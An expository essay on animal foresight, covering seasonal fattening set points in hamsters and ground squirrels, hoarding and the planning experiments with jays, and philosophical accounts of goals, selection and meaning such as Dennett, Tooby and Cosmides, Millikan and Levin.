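Hamsters can lose a third of their weight beside a full food dish, although hunger normally stops an animal from getting so thin. Stewart and colleagues therefore tested whether the seasonal programme uses the same signals as ordinary hunger. They used 35 hamsters, about half kept in long days and the rest in short days for 12 weeks, and removed the food from half of each group for 16 hours overnight. The fasted hamsters lost about 1.5 g.

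| Gene in the hypothalamus | After 12 weeks of short days | After a night without food |
|---|---|---|
| *Sst* | More active | No change |
| *Npy*, which promotes eating | No change | More active |

Each gene responded to only one kind of change, so the seasonal programme and present hunger seem to act through at least partly separate pathways. Hamsters lose weight in short days without running out of food, and their brains don't respond to the low weight as an emergency. The fast lasted only sixteen hours and didn't measurably reduce the hamsters' fat, so a longer one might have affected *Sst* as well.

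The pathways also converge at some point. Blood insulin fell both in short days and after the night without food. More importantly, a hamster regains weight after going hungry, but only up to the weight appropriate for the season.

### The weight due on the date

Suppose a hamster weighs 40 g in summer and loses 1 g a week once the days are short (these numbers are invented). After six weeks it weighs 34 g. An experimenter then underfeeds it for two weeks, until it weighs 28 g, and gives it unlimited food again. What should it weigh two weeks later, in week 10?

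- If it follows a fixed list of weekly changes, it loses another 2 g and weighs 26 g.
- If it defends the weight it had before the fast, it goes back to 34 g.
- If it defends the weight due on that date, it goes up to 30 g.

This is a displacement test that changes the animal's weight instead of its location. The first hamster is like a young starling that flies parallel to its old route. Real hamsters behave like the third one. *An appetite for growth* describes how underfed Siberian (Djungarian) hamsters regain only the weight appropriate to the time they have spent in short days.

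The biologist Nicholas Mrosovsky found the same kind of regulation in ground squirrels and called it a sliding set point. He later introduced the word "rheostasis" for the general case, in which, as Wood (2025) explains in *Perspective*, the body still defends a level but the level itself changes. Ruf and colleagues cite an experiment by Barnes and Mrosovsky in which ground squirrels reached the weight they had been due to reach despite a temporary food shortage. Squirrels also recover quickly after surgeons remove much of their fat.

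The regulation can be written as a simple equation:

rate of weight change = k × (m*(t) − m)

Here m is the animal's present weight, m*(t) is the weight due at time t, and k is how quickly the animal corrects a difference between the two. If m* never changed, this would be an ordinary thermostat for weight. In a seasonal animal, the timer or clock slowly moves m* up and down.

An animal that works this way compares its weight with a target for that day and corrects the difference. The equation doesn't require a squirrel in July to represent winter or to store its target weight for September, because the clock will have changed the target by then. Whether this kind of feedback is enough for a goal is a separate question.

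Restoring lost fat may not involve much behaviour. According to *The regulation of total body fat*, seasonal animals that have had fat surgically removed return to the same body fat level as animals that had no surgery without eating more, mostly because their remaining fat grows. It would be strange to describe this as choosing an action to reach a goal. Marmots fattening in autumn do eat more and pick fattier food, but a seasonal change in appetite and taste would be enough to explain that.

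Nobody knows how the brain moves the set point. One clue is that hibernators become temporarily insensitive to leptin, a hormone that normally signals how much fat the body has and limits further fattening. Wood suggests that tanycytes adjust the set point, because they receive information about both the season and the body's fuel supplies. She proposes that the number of tiny sensory hairs on these cells changes with the season and alters their sensitivity. If she is right, deleting the genes that build the hairs should disrupt preparation for winter, but no one has yet done this in a hibernator.

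### When winters change

A programme that selection shaped in past winters can mistime fattening when winters change. Day length on a given date stays the same as the climate warms, so a jumping mouse that relies on it will fatten at the usual time even if the cold arrives a month later. Ground squirrels have a similar problem, because day length sets their internal clock.

Present temperatures can still alter parts of the schedule. Chmura and colleagues (2023) studied arctic ground squirrels in Alaska over 25 years, during which the soil around their burrows began to freeze later. Torpid squirrels have to produce some heat to avoid freezing, and they also started doing this later in the winter. Females ended hibernation about four days earlier per decade, but males did not.

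The later heating is easily explained as a direct response to burrow temperature. It saves energy and doesn't require the squirrel to know anything about the coming winter. If females continue to emerge earlier and males don't adjust, some females could be ready to mate before enough males are. Arctic ground squirrels breed as soon as the females emerge, the breeding season lasts only two weeks, and each female is in heat on a single day.

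Natural selection might eventually correct the males' timing. Grabek and colleagues found the kind of variation between squirrels that selection requires, although they studied another species and the start of hibernation, not the end. The correction would take generations, as squirrels whose clocks were wrong died or failed to breed.

Ruf and colleagues predict that more alpine marmots will die if the changing climate disrupts their summer feeding, makes them use more energy in winter or delays their emergence in spring, for instance through more frequent storms. This prediction has not yet been confirmed. A late spring could be dangerous because a marmot stops feeding in autumn, months before the weather that delays its emergence, and nothing in the known mechanism would make it put on extra fat for an unusually long winter.

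## Food hoarding, from squirrels to jays

Marmots store food for the winter as fat, but squirrels and jays hide it and have to find it again. Hoarding looks more like planning than fattening does, because people who bury something usually mean to dig it up. In some species, hoarding seems to be a fixed programme. Biologists have argued since 2007 about whether jays also plan for the next day.

The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt carried out the classic deprivation test in the mid-twentieth century. He reared red squirrels by hand, on liquid food, in cages with bare floors, so they had never handled a nut, dug in soil or watched another squirrel bury anything. When he gave them nuts, they ate some and then carried others around the cage. They scratched at the hard floor, pushed the nut down with their snouts and swept their paws over it as if to cover it with earth, though it remained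 in full view.

The squirrels can't have learned this from burying food or living through a winter. They made the covering movements even when there was nothing to cover the nut with, so each movement probably triggers the next whether or not it has worked. They may still have wanted to hide the nut, but that doesn't require any idea of winter.

Black-capped chickadees, small North American birds that hide seeds one at a time, hoard most in autumn. In the 1990s, Sara Shettleworth and colleagues found that captive chickadees stored more food when the artificial days were short. This is cue substitution, because the days were short but food was not scarce. Vladimir Pravosudov later gave mountain chickadees implants that kept a stress hormone, corticosterone, moderately high for weeks, and these birds stored more than birds with dummy implants. They also ate more, so the hormone may have acted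 partly by increasing appetite.

Jays have a strong urge to hoard too. Scrub jays with no suitable food will hide stones. In experiments by de Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007), western scrub jays (now called California scrub jays) kept storing food that never brought them a reward, as long as they had no choice of where to put it. When they could choose between two places and only one brought a reward, they quickly learned to use that one.

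The outcome of hoarding therefore seems to have little effect on a jay's urge to hoard, but it does affect where the jay stores food. Since a jay would probably store something anyway, the debate about planning is about what it stores and where.

### What would count as foresight

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, holds that only humans can act to meet a need they do not currently have. On this view, a hungry animal can look for food and a full one can hoard by instinct, but no animal can hoard in anticipation of later hunger. People anticipate later hunger when they shop for dinner after a large lunch.

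Suddendorf and Corballis ask for more than this. They distinguish three ways in which memory can prepare an animal for the future:

- *Procedural*: the animal learns to respond to a present signal of something about to happen, as a dog salivates at a sound that precedes food.
- *Semantic*: it knows a general fact, such as that the sun will set, and can use the fact without a signal.
- *Episodic*: it imagines a particular event, such as this evening's sunset with the light gradually fading.

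Only the last is mental time travel. To show it in an animal, they want voluntary behaviour that solves a problem which has not yet appeared, and experiments that rule out chance, innate tendencies and the two simpler kinds of memory. The evidence would be most convincing if the animal used its foresight in new situations and for different kinds of problem.

This is a reasonable standard for mental time travel, but a represented goal requires less. A jay might know that a certain room has no food in the morning and store some there for that reason. It would then be acting on a represented future outcome, even if it never pictured itself waking up hungry. An experiment could therefore fail to meet Suddendorf and Corballis's standard and still show that a jay can represent a goal for the next day.

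### What a jay remembers about its food

In humans, remembering and foreseeing particular events seem to be connected. Suddendorf and Corballis point out that some amnesic patients who cannot answer simple questions about yesterday also cannot say what might happen tomorrow. Evidence that jays remember particular events would therefore make it more plausible that they can foresee particular events too.

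Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, review the experiment that began this research, which Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published in 1998. Scrub jays hid peanuts, which keep, and wax worms, which they like but which rot. Birds that had learned that worms rot searched mainly for worms after 4 hours, but searched for peanuts after 124 hours. Birds that had only found fresh worms looked for worms both times. The researchers had removed all the food before the searches so that its smell could not guide the birds, and about six of the eight birds in each group still searched first where the researchers had predicted.

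In a later experiment, jays hid peanuts and crickets in a different tray on each of three days. They got the first two trays back on days four and five and found that the three-day-old crickets had gone bad, although in their earlier experience crickets that old were still fresh. When they got the third tray back on day six, they searched it mainly for peanuts.

This is close to a devaluation test, because the birds lost interest in crickets they had hidden before they learned what made the crickets less valuable. It suggests that a jay searching a tray has a represented goal, a hidden piece of food of a certain kind and age, although that food is already there and only seconds away.

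The jay may be able to tell whether its crickets are still good without reliving the day it hid them. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, reproduced the result with a simulated bird. As the days pass, its memory of each piece of food moves from one group of simulated neurons to the next, so the group that becomes active when the bird sees the tray indicates the food's age. Finding bad crickets weakens the link between "cricket of this age" and searching, so the bird is also less likely to search for crickets of that age in the third tray.

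### Tomorrow's breakfast

In 2007, Caroline Raby, Clayton and colleagues reported that scrub jays seemed to provide for the next day's breakfast. National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* describes a set-up with three rooms. In the evening the birds could eat powdered pine nuts, which they could not hide, and then they went without food overnight. In the morning the researchers shut each bird for two hours in one of two rooms, one that always had breakfast and one that never did.

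After six days of this, the birds got whole pine nuts one evening and could hide them in either room. According to Pendleton and Clayton, the eight jays stored an average of about 16.3 nuts in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other (P = 0.02). The birds had never been able to store anything in the experiment before, so they can't have learned which room was better by digging up earlier stores.

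In a second experiment, the jays got breakfast in both rooms, always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When they could later hide both foods, they hid more kibble in the peanut room and more peanuts in the kibble room.

Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, takes the second result as evidence that jays can plan for a future need, contrary to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Pendleton and Clayton interpret the first result similarly and stress that the birds were full when they stored the nuts. But those birds had been hungry in one of the rooms on three earlier mornings, so their choice could reflect what had happened in each room rather than what they expected to happen there next.

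### Storing food that a full bird doesn't want

Other experiments used specific satiety to put a jay's present appetite in conflict with its future one. As in people, eating a lot of one food reduces a jay's interest in that food without much affecting its interest in others.

Sérgio Correia and colleagues (2007) let scrub jays eat their fill of one food before storing food, and of another before recovering what they had stored. In the first trial the birds stored less of the food they had just eaten, as expected from their present appetite. In the second and third trials they switched to storing the food they would want at recovery. Lucy Cheke and Clayton (2012) later reported that Eurasian jays could provide for two different future appetites.

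The switch after the first trial would be expected if the jays were planning, because they could not know in advance what the researchers would feed them before recovery. It would also be expected if they had learned from the first recovery which food was worth storing. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* summarises another objection to the scrub jay experiment, from Suddendorf and Corballis, that the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

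Results from other animals are mixed. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reports that squirrel monkeys acted for a future need that differed from their present one, while rats and rhesus macaques appear to have failed to do so.

### How a jay could do it by association

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes two simpler explanations. According to the *mnemonic association hypothesis*, a jay that recovers food it wants remembers having hidden it, and becomes more likely to store that food in the same way again. According to the *compensatory caching hypothesis*, a jay tends to store a food in places where it has found little of that food.

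Mnemonic association can explain the satiety experiments but not the breakfast experiment, because those birds had not recovered any food. Compensatory caching can explain the breakfast experiment, and it would also be useful in the wild, since a jay that spreads each kind of food widely will lose less to a thief that takes only one kind. American crows do something similar when they carry walnuts up to 2 km from the tree before hiding them.

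Planning offers one explanation where this account needs two, but both rely on fairly simple learning, and a jay could easily have both mechanisms. Planning also doesn't explain why jays hide stones, or why they continue to hoard when they never benefit from it.

Brea and colleagues built both mechanisms into a computer model. For each food and place, the simulated jay has a caching weight w between 0 and 1, and a higher weight makes it more likely to store that food there. While the bird is very hungry for the food in that place, the weight grows at the rate

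dw/dt = (1 − w) / τ

where τ is a time constant that differs between birds. After t minutes of hunger, a weight that started at w₀ has become

w = 1 − (1 − w₀)e^(−t/τ)

The breakfast experiment then works as follows, in a simplified version with an invented starting weight of 0.2 for both rooms and a τ of 300 minutes, which is within the range the model allows:

1. The jay spends three mornings in the room without breakfast. It is hungry there for six hours altogether, or 360 minutes, and the room's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.76.
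2. In the breakfast room the jay soon eats, and its hunger falls below the level at which the weight grows. The weight stays close to 0.2.
3. On the test evening the jay has nuts to hide. Its present hunger affects its readiness to store food in both rooms equally, so the weights make the difference.
4. If everything else cancels out, the jay is almost four times as ready to store a nut in the room without breakfast as in the other.

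None of these steps refers to the next morning, and the result does not depend on how hungry the jay is on the test evening. The model can explain the peanut and kibble experiment in the same way, because it gives the jay a separate hunger for each food. A jay that has eaten only peanuts in a room is still hungry for kibble there, so the weight for storing kibble in that room grows.

The satiety experiments depend on a different part of the model. When a bird recovers fresh food, the weight for storing that food in that place increases by

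Δw = α × p × (1 − w)

where α is a learning rate and p is how ready the bird is to eat the food at that moment. If p is 0.9 for peanuts and 0.1 for a food the bird has just filled up on, the peanut weight grows nine times as much from the same starting point. At the next trial the bird is full of peanuts again, but the higher weight can outweigh its lack of appetite.

Weights can also fall. In another experiment, de Kort's team moved some jays' food from the tray where the birds had hidden it to one they had not been able to use. After two such trials, these birds preferred to store food in the other tray. In the model, each failed search at the old tray lowers that tray's weight.

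Brea and colleagues compared the model with 28 published experiments on jays. With as many simulated birds as real ones, it reproduced the most important statistical results in about half of the simulated runs. With ten times as many birds, it reproduced 85–90% of them. They also built a model that plans by replaying remembered sequences of events before it stores anything, but it did no better.

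This is a strong reason to doubt that the jay experiments demonstrate planning, but it is not evidence that jays don't plan. The replay model fitted the data about as well, and a different planning model might fit better. The researchers also adjusted the learning model separately for each experiment. With one set of parameters for all 28, the models they considered could not capture how much the results varied, which may have been due to the season or another unmeasured factor.

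### Testing the explanations against each other

Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which planning and compensation should lead to opposite choices. Every morning for nine days, a Eurasian jay spent 15 minutes with access to one of three rooms. The rooms changed in a three-day rotation, while food was available every other day. A bird that got food on the first day had this experience:

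| Room | Days there | What the jay found | What it should find next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | Food, nothing, food | Nothing, on day 10 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | Nothing, food, nothing | Food, on day 11 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9 | Food, nothing, food | Nothing, on day 12 |

A jay that plans should store food in room 1 and perhaps room 3, while one that compensates should prefer room 2, where it had found food least often. About three hours after the last morning visit, each bird had 15 minutes to store food in any of the rooms.

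The three birds on this schedule stored almost the same amount in every room: 3, 2 and 2 items for one bird; 8, 7 and 7 for another; and 9, 8 and 8 for the third. The three birds on the opposite schedule stored less evenly. A statistical comparison using all six birds assigned a probability of 72% to the birds ignoring the differences between rooms, 16% to compensation and about 0.2% to planning.

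An earlier version of the experiment, which used two kinds of nut and also had six birds, supported neither explanation. One jay, Lisbon, put all seven of its nuts where a planner should have, but it did not store food like a planner in the later experiment. Another jay stored nothing.

These results don't refute the breakfast experiment. They come from another species, and the birds had to follow two overlapping cycles, whereas Raby's scrub jays only had to learn that one room had breakfast and the other didn't. The Eurasian jays also had little reason to plan, because they risked at most 15 minutes in a room without food before returning to their aviary. Amodio and colleagues say that testing six birds once each could have missed all but very large effects.

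*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) notes that a closer attempt to repeat the breakfast result, in Canada jays, also failed. Brea and colleagues suggest that six birds may have been too few to show the effect. This is plausible, but small samples also make positive results less reliable, and the original experiment used only eight scrub jays. The best next step would be to repeat Raby's experiment with many more scrub jays.

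However, even a successful repeat would not distinguish planning from compensation. Brea and colleagues propose a new experiment to compare their learning and replay models. Based on simulations, they expect it would need only a moderate number of birds.

Another experiment could use two rooms in which a jay goes hungry equally often. In the evening, a coloured light would show which room it will wake up in. After the jay has had time to learn this, it would get whole nuts on a single evening, with no earlier chance to store any. If it has only learned where it gets hungry, it should treat the rooms alike. If it expects a particular morning, it should store more in the room that the light indicates. The researchers would also need a light for a room that always has breakfast, to check that a light doesn't just attract the bird to the room paired with it.

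### Thieves, tools and tokens

Jays also seem to guard against future theft. Pendleton and Clayton describe scrub jays that hid food while another bird watched. When the jays could later return alone, they moved about two items on average, compared with almost none if they had hidden the food in private. The jays that moved their food had stolen food themselves, which suggests that they used their own experience to predict what the watcher would do.

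A jay could also follow a learned or inherited rule to move food that another bird has seen, without expecting a theft. Related results have been hard to repeat. According to *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, Eurasian jays in front of an onlooker showed no clear preference for where to hide food or which food to hide, even though the researchers used the same laboratory and birds as in the earlier successful studies. Age and learning may have changed the birds. Some kept the food and hid it later in their home aviaries, where it may have been safer.

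Experiments with tools avoid the problem that jays already have an urge to hoard. Many are versions of the "spoon test", which the psychologist Endel Tulving based on a story about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the pudding because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. To pass the test, an animal that has seen a problem must collect the right tool somewhere else and keep it for later.

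In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens chose and kept a tool, or a token they could exchange for food, for use up to 17 hours later. Ravens don't normally use tools in the wild, so an inherited hoarding programme can't explain this. Pendleton and Clayton also cite experiments in which New Caledonian crows chose tools for later use and changed their choice when the future task changed.

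However, an animal has to learn what a tool is for, usually by getting food with it, and the tool may then become attractive in itself. A raven that picks up the tool for this reason would look like one that pictures tomorrow's task. Brea and colleagues cite earlier work showing that simple reinforcement learning can explain tool experiments in both apes and corvids (the crow family, which includes jays and ravens). The crows' change of choice is harder to explain this way. A tool with a fixed value should be equally attractive whatever comes next, unless the crow has also learned which tool goes with which situation.

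### From breakfast to winter

If the breakfast experiment does show planning, it shows a represented horizon of about half a day, from the evening to the next morning. Amodio and colleagues note that in the wild, Eurasian jays and Clark's nutcrackers get through a long, harsh season mainly on food they stored the season before. If a jay hides an acorn in October and eats it in February, the delay is about four months, roughly 240 times as long as in the experiment.

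Evidence that scrub jays plan for the next morning doesn't show that they can plan for a winter four months away. The jays had been through the same kind of morning several times in a week and only had to expect another. A jay that stored acorns because it foresaw February would have to remember a winter many months earlier, while surrounded by food. Pendleton and Clayton accept that planning the next day's feeding, as jays may do, is on a much smaller scale than imagining events decades away, as people do.

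Associative learning could work over months. In the model by Brea and colleagues, a jay learns when it recovers its food, because seeing the hiding place reactivates its memory of what it put there. A jay that found good acorns under a certain kind of tree in February could be more likely to use such places the next October, without looking ahead in either month. Having many stores need not prevent this. *Remembering the “when”* (2026) tested associative memory models on simulations of about 20,000 caching events, with three foods and 1,000 possible hiding places, and found that the models could remember well what was where and for how long.

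A young jay hoarding before its first winter is presumably responding to the season and to an inherited urge, like a chickadee on short days. It has no winter to remember and has never dug up a store in the snow, so neither foresight based on memory nor learning from recovering food can explain its hoarding. Suddendorf and Corballis make the same point about hibernators that hoard food before a winter they have never experienced.

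An older jay has been through at least one winter, so it might hoard partly because it remembers being hungry. Researchers could test this by giving some young jays plenty of food in their first winter and others much less, then comparing what they store the following autumn. But even if the hungry birds stored more, hunger might only have raised their caching weights.

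## Whose horizon the behaviour reflects

A young jay that buries acorns before its first winter benefits months later, although it has never experienced a winter. Most of the animals in the earlier sections are in a similar position. The table's last column lists a represented horizon only where the results would be hard to explain without one, and marks cases where a longer horizon is still possible.

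| Animal and behaviour | Payoff delay | What steers it | Tests | Longest represented horizon the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodical cicada waiting underground | 13 or 17 years | Yearly cycles of the host tree; body weight | Cue substitution | None |
| Young starling on its first migration | Months | A heading, probably inherited | Displacement | None beyond keeping to the heading |
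| Young cuckoo on its first migration | Most of a year | Inherited headings, perhaps with signposts or a map | Natural deprivation; displacement | None for certain; about four months if it has a stored destination |
| Adult starling going back to its winter range | Months | Memory of the range | Displacement | Several weeks |
| Monarch flying to Mexico | Months | Sun and magnetic compasses, which cold reverses | Displacement; cue substitution | Moments, to get back on course |
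| Young salmon at sea | One to five years | Inherited responses to magnetic fields | Simulated displacement | None |
| Adult salmon returning to spawn | Months | Remembered odours, probably a remembered magnetic field | Cue substitution | Weeks or months, if the magnetic hypothesis is right |
| Ground squirrel fattening | Up to nine months | Circannual clock | Constant conditions; temporary food shortage | None beyond the weight due that day |
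| Young red squirrel burying nuts | Months | Inherited sequence of movements | Deprivation | None |
| Jay storing food | About four months | Season; where it has found food or gone hungry | Close to devaluation; breakfast experiment | Seconds; half a day if the breakfast experiment shows planning |

The delay before a behaviour benefits an animal is a poor guide to how far ahead the animal represents. The cicada waits longest and may represent nothing about the future, while an adult starling represents a place several weeks' travel away. Yet the cicada's behaviour closely fits an event 17 years ahead, which raises the question of what has that 17-year horizon if the nymph doesn't represent it. The horizon might belong to natural selection, to the nymph in some broader sense of having a goal, or literally to nothing.

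### Reasons that nobody had

Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, which helps keep it free of disease. They are responding to a chemical that corpses give off, and they have no concept of death or hygiene. Once we know about the chemical, we can't credit ants with a concern for hygiene, but hygiene still helps explain why they respond to the chemical this way.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of reason a free-floating rationale, meaning a good reason for a behaviour that no animal ever had in mind. When an animal turns out to be too simple to have the reason we gave it, he suggests attributing the reason to the evolving lineage instead. He says that "Mother Nature" recognised the reason, and adds that this means nobody did.

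The best argument for free-floating rationales is that they are facts about the world that biologists discover rather than invent. Dennett compares them to centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were any physicists. Similarly, if ecologists are right about predator satiation, predators' limited appetite was a reason for cicadas to emerge together long before anyone studied them. Knowing this reason also lets us infer that the brood would have done just as well if other birds had done the eating, which we could not infer from a complete list of eaten cicadas.

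Once we know how the nymph's timing works and which cicadas left descendants, calling predator satiation "the reason" predicts nothing new. A sceptic can therefore call the rationale redundant, but the same is true of centres of gravity, which are still useful summaries. The comparison also shows the limits of Dennett's idea. An asteroid's centre of gravity summarises where its mass lies and isn't an extra object that pulls on things. Likewise, a rationale that mentions year 17 summarises what happened to past cicadas and isn't something that looks ahead.

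Dennett has also argued that human thoughts get their meaning from natural selection, much as a computer's states get theirs from its programmer. Nanay (2006), in *The biological plausibility of Dennett's position*, objects that this argument misunderstands how selection works. The comparison does look weak, because selection, unlike a programmer, never has anything in mind.

### What selection adds up

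The replicator equation shows how selection changes the share of each type in a population:

new share = old share × own fitness ÷ mean fitness

Suppose that 10% of the warblers in a wood migrate in autumn and 90% stay, and that the young of each type are always the same type (all the numbers are invented). Let fitness be the number of warblers alive next year for each one alive now, counting survivors and young. In a hard winter, fitness is 1.2 for migrants and 0.8 for residents. Mean fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.84, so the migrants' share rises to 0.1 × 1.2 ÷ 0.84, or 14.3%. Their share is 20% after a second hard winter and 86.5% after ten.

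Suppose winters become permanently mild after the tenth year. Stayers then have a fitness of 1.2, and leavers, who still face the dangers of the journey, have 0.9. In the tenth year, the leavers' share rises by exactly as much as it would if hard winters were going to continue for a century. It starts to fall only after the first mild winter, when it drops to 82.8%, and it reaches 26.5% after ten mild winters. A planner who knew about the change would have started reducing the share earlier, but the equation has no term for future winters.

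The ratio of leavers to stayers makes this clearer. Each winter multiplies the ratio by the leavers' fitness divided by the stayers' fitness, so after n winters

Lₙ / Sₙ = (L₀ / S₀) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where r₁ is the fitness ratio in the first winter, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The make-up of the population is then a running total of past payoffs, apart from mutation and chance, which the equation leaves out.

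A long delay between a behaviour and its benefit doesn't affect selection as long as the benefit arrives before descendants are counted. For a 17-year cicada, one step of the equation covers a 17-year generation, and a nymph that emerges alone in year 15 has usually left no descendants by the end of those 17 years.

Selection can prepare a population even for rare disasters if they have happened often enough before. For example, a hypothetical type of ground squirrel might put on extra fat, which lowers its fitness to 0.9 times that of other squirrels in an ordinary year but raises it to three times theirs in an extreme winter.

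- If every tenth winter is extreme, the ratio of fatter squirrels to others changes by 0.9⁹ × 3 = 1.16 each decade, and the fatter type spreads.
- If every twentieth winter is extreme, the ratio changes by 0.9¹⁹ × 3 = 0.41 every twenty years, and the fatter type dies out, though the extreme winters are just as deadly.
- If there has never been an extreme winter, the extra fat has only had costs, and the fatter type keeps declining however close the first one is.

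The extra fat a squirrel puts on in an ordinary autumn reflects how often disasters struck its ancestors. It looks like insurance against a disaster the squirrel has never seen, but today's population would carry the same extra fat even if no disaster were ever going to happen again.

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides take this view of adaptations generally. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they write that selection built today's adaptations "without foreknowledge" of today's conditions, and that adaptations evolve in response to whatever repeats. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, similarly treats the statement that a trait is an adaptation as a claim about the past.

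They were arguing against researchers who mainly studied how well present behaviour serves present reproduction. One of these, Austin Hughes, thought it "very weak methodologically" to explain what organisms do now by past advantages. The two approaches usually agree because the present usually resembles the past. When it doesn't, past advantages seem to explain behaviour better. For example, a monarch chilled in an Ohio incubator in autumn heads north, which is useless to it there but makes sense for a butterfly whose ancestors wintered in Mexico.

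A process without foresight can still produce refined results. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, compare an evolving lineage to a ship that can never go into dry dock, so its crew must replace it plank by plank while it stays afloat. Human engineers, by contrast, can start again from scratch. Selection can also miss a solution that would be obvious to an engineer, because the right mutation never occurs. However, it isn't limited by any engineer's intelligence, and Tooby and Cosmides think it can produce solutions that only an omniscient engineer could have designed. This is probably the best reason one might credit selection with a horizon. But the warblers show that selection under past conditions alone can produce an excellent fit to the future, as long as the future is like the past.

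### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides also reject the idea that selection produced organisms whose own goal is reproduction. In a sentence quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they write that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". In the wiki's example, if human taste maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They still like cheeseburgers because their sense of taste suits an environment in which calories were scarce.

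The distinction fits most of the animals in the table. A hand-reared squirrel that makes sweeping movements over a nut on a bare floor, as if covering it with earth, is carrying out a sequence that helped its ancestors. It would stop if it were checking whether the sequence helped it.

An animal that only executes adaptations could still plan, because planning could be one of those adaptations. A chess computer only executes instructions, but some of those instructions make it work out what the board could look like several moves ahead. Calling an animal an adaptation executor rules out the goal of maximising fitness in general, but leaves open whether the animal represents a winter range, the next day's food or nothing at all.

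In their 1990 paper, Tooby and Cosmides accept that some psychological mechanisms contain goal-seeking parts, which regulate behaviour until the world matches an internally represented state. They warn against confusing these parts with evolution, which also involves a kind of feedback and so resembles goal-seeking. People who confuse the two conclude that evolution's "goal" must also be the organism's. An adult starling that turns northwest from Switzerland has a place as its goal, and nothing about its behaviour suggests that it wants to leave descendants.

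### Can selection give a state its meaning?

Selection might also contribute to the organism's own horizon by fixing what its internal states are about. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers who defend teleosemantics hold that what an inner state stands for depends on what selection, or learning, kept it for. The frog's retina contains what Tooby and Cosmides call "bug detectors", which respond to small moving shapes. On Millikan's view, their activity stands for food, because snapping at such shapes fed the frog's ancestors, and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet dangled by an experimenter.

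A big advantage of teleosemantics is that it can explain error. If a state stood for whatever triggered it, the frog could never be wrong, because its state would mean "bug or pellet" and one or the other would always be there when the state occurred. Teleosemantics also explains how an animal can have a false state about something it has never met.

A teleosemantic account could extend an animal's horizon considerably. A thrush nightingale fattens in a magnetic field like that of northern Egypt, and selection presumably kept this response because the birds next had to cross a desert. On this account, the bird's internal state might mean "there is a desert ahead". The state that makes a warbler restless as the days shorten might mean "winter is coming". These birds would have states about the future although they have never seen a desert or a winter.

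But it isn't clear how far ahead such meanings reach. The nightingale's response led its ancestors to eat more and grow fatter, which got them across the Sahara and let them breed the following spring. Selection could have kept the response for any of these effects, so the state might concern the next meal or an event eight months away. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) argues that picking out "the" function of a trait from a chain of effects is partly a matter of convention. Millikan thinks the uncertainty is usually confined within narrow limits. She may be right about whether a frog's state concerns food or small dark things, since this choice makes little difference to the timing. But the length of a payoff delay depends on which link in the chain is chosen.

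Okasha discusses a case in which the goal of a behaviour differs from its benefit. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light show that they follow the light intensity, and the philosopher Larry Wright took a constant light level to be their goal. The benefit comes from something that normally accompanies that light level, which Wright thought was oxygen and Okasha thinks is more likely to be safety from predators. Under a lamp, the plankton still keep to that light level but are no safer for it.

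Even if the nightingale's state means "there is a desert ahead", it would still only prompt the bird to eat, and would not represent crossing the desert as a goal. Teleosemantics can help explain what an adult starling's memory of its winter range represents, but researchers needed a displacement test to show that the starling uses that memory to navigate.

### The cognitive light cone

Michael Levin, a biologist who studies how bodies regenerate, wants to compare all agents on one scale, whatever they are made of. His cognitive light cone measures how far in space and time an agent's largest goals extend. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, compares a bacterium, which manages the sugar concentration around it, with humans, who can pursue goals that extend beyond their own lifetimes. According to the paper, a dog is somewhere in between,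 and probably cannot care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months' time.

The scale depends on what an agent can care about, which may be much more than it can affect. Doctor and colleagues draw a separate cone for the physical states an agent could reach. A person can care about a distant galaxy that he can never influence. Conversely, a cuckoo in Finland can fly to Angola whether or not it cares about being there.

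However, they give two criteria for having a goal. They compare intelligences by the largest goals each can "represent and work" towards, which seems to require that a goal be represented. But they also say that goal-directedness needs no high-level self-awareness, only "a cybernetic kind of teleonomic functionality", which a thermostat has. Chis-Ciure and Levin's later paper, *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, defines the light cone by the scale of the goal state that a system can reliably achieve despite obstacles, and doesn't mention representation in the definition.

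These criteria give very different rankings:

| Animal | Furthest outcome it represents | Furthest end it reliably reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Periodical cicada | None shown | 13 or 17 years |
| Young cuckoo | None for certain | About four months, thousands of kilometres away |
| Adult starling | Several weeks | Several weeks |
| Dog | Less than two months, according to Doctor and colleagues | About nine weeks |

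A dog's pregnancy lasts nine weeks. During that time her body works towards a litter of puppies and compensates for many kinds of disturbance, so by the looser criterion she has a goal two months ahead, though not one 100 miles away. A young cuckoo meets the looser criterion for both time and distance, and a cicada nymph has a goal further ahead in time than either. The remark about the dog therefore makes sense only if a goal has to be represented. If that requirement were applied consistently, the cicada would have almost no light cone.

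It's also hard to say what end an animal reliably reaches. When Karban and colleagues made peach trees go through two seasonal cycles in one year, the cicada nymphs on their roots came out a year early. If the nymphs' goal was to emerge after 17 years, a simple disturbance was enough to make them miss it, but if it was to emerge after 17 cycles of the tree, they met it exactly. Their behaviour doesn't show which goal to attribute to them. The same problem arises with young starlings, which missed their winter range after being flown to Switzerland but kept to roughly the right heading.

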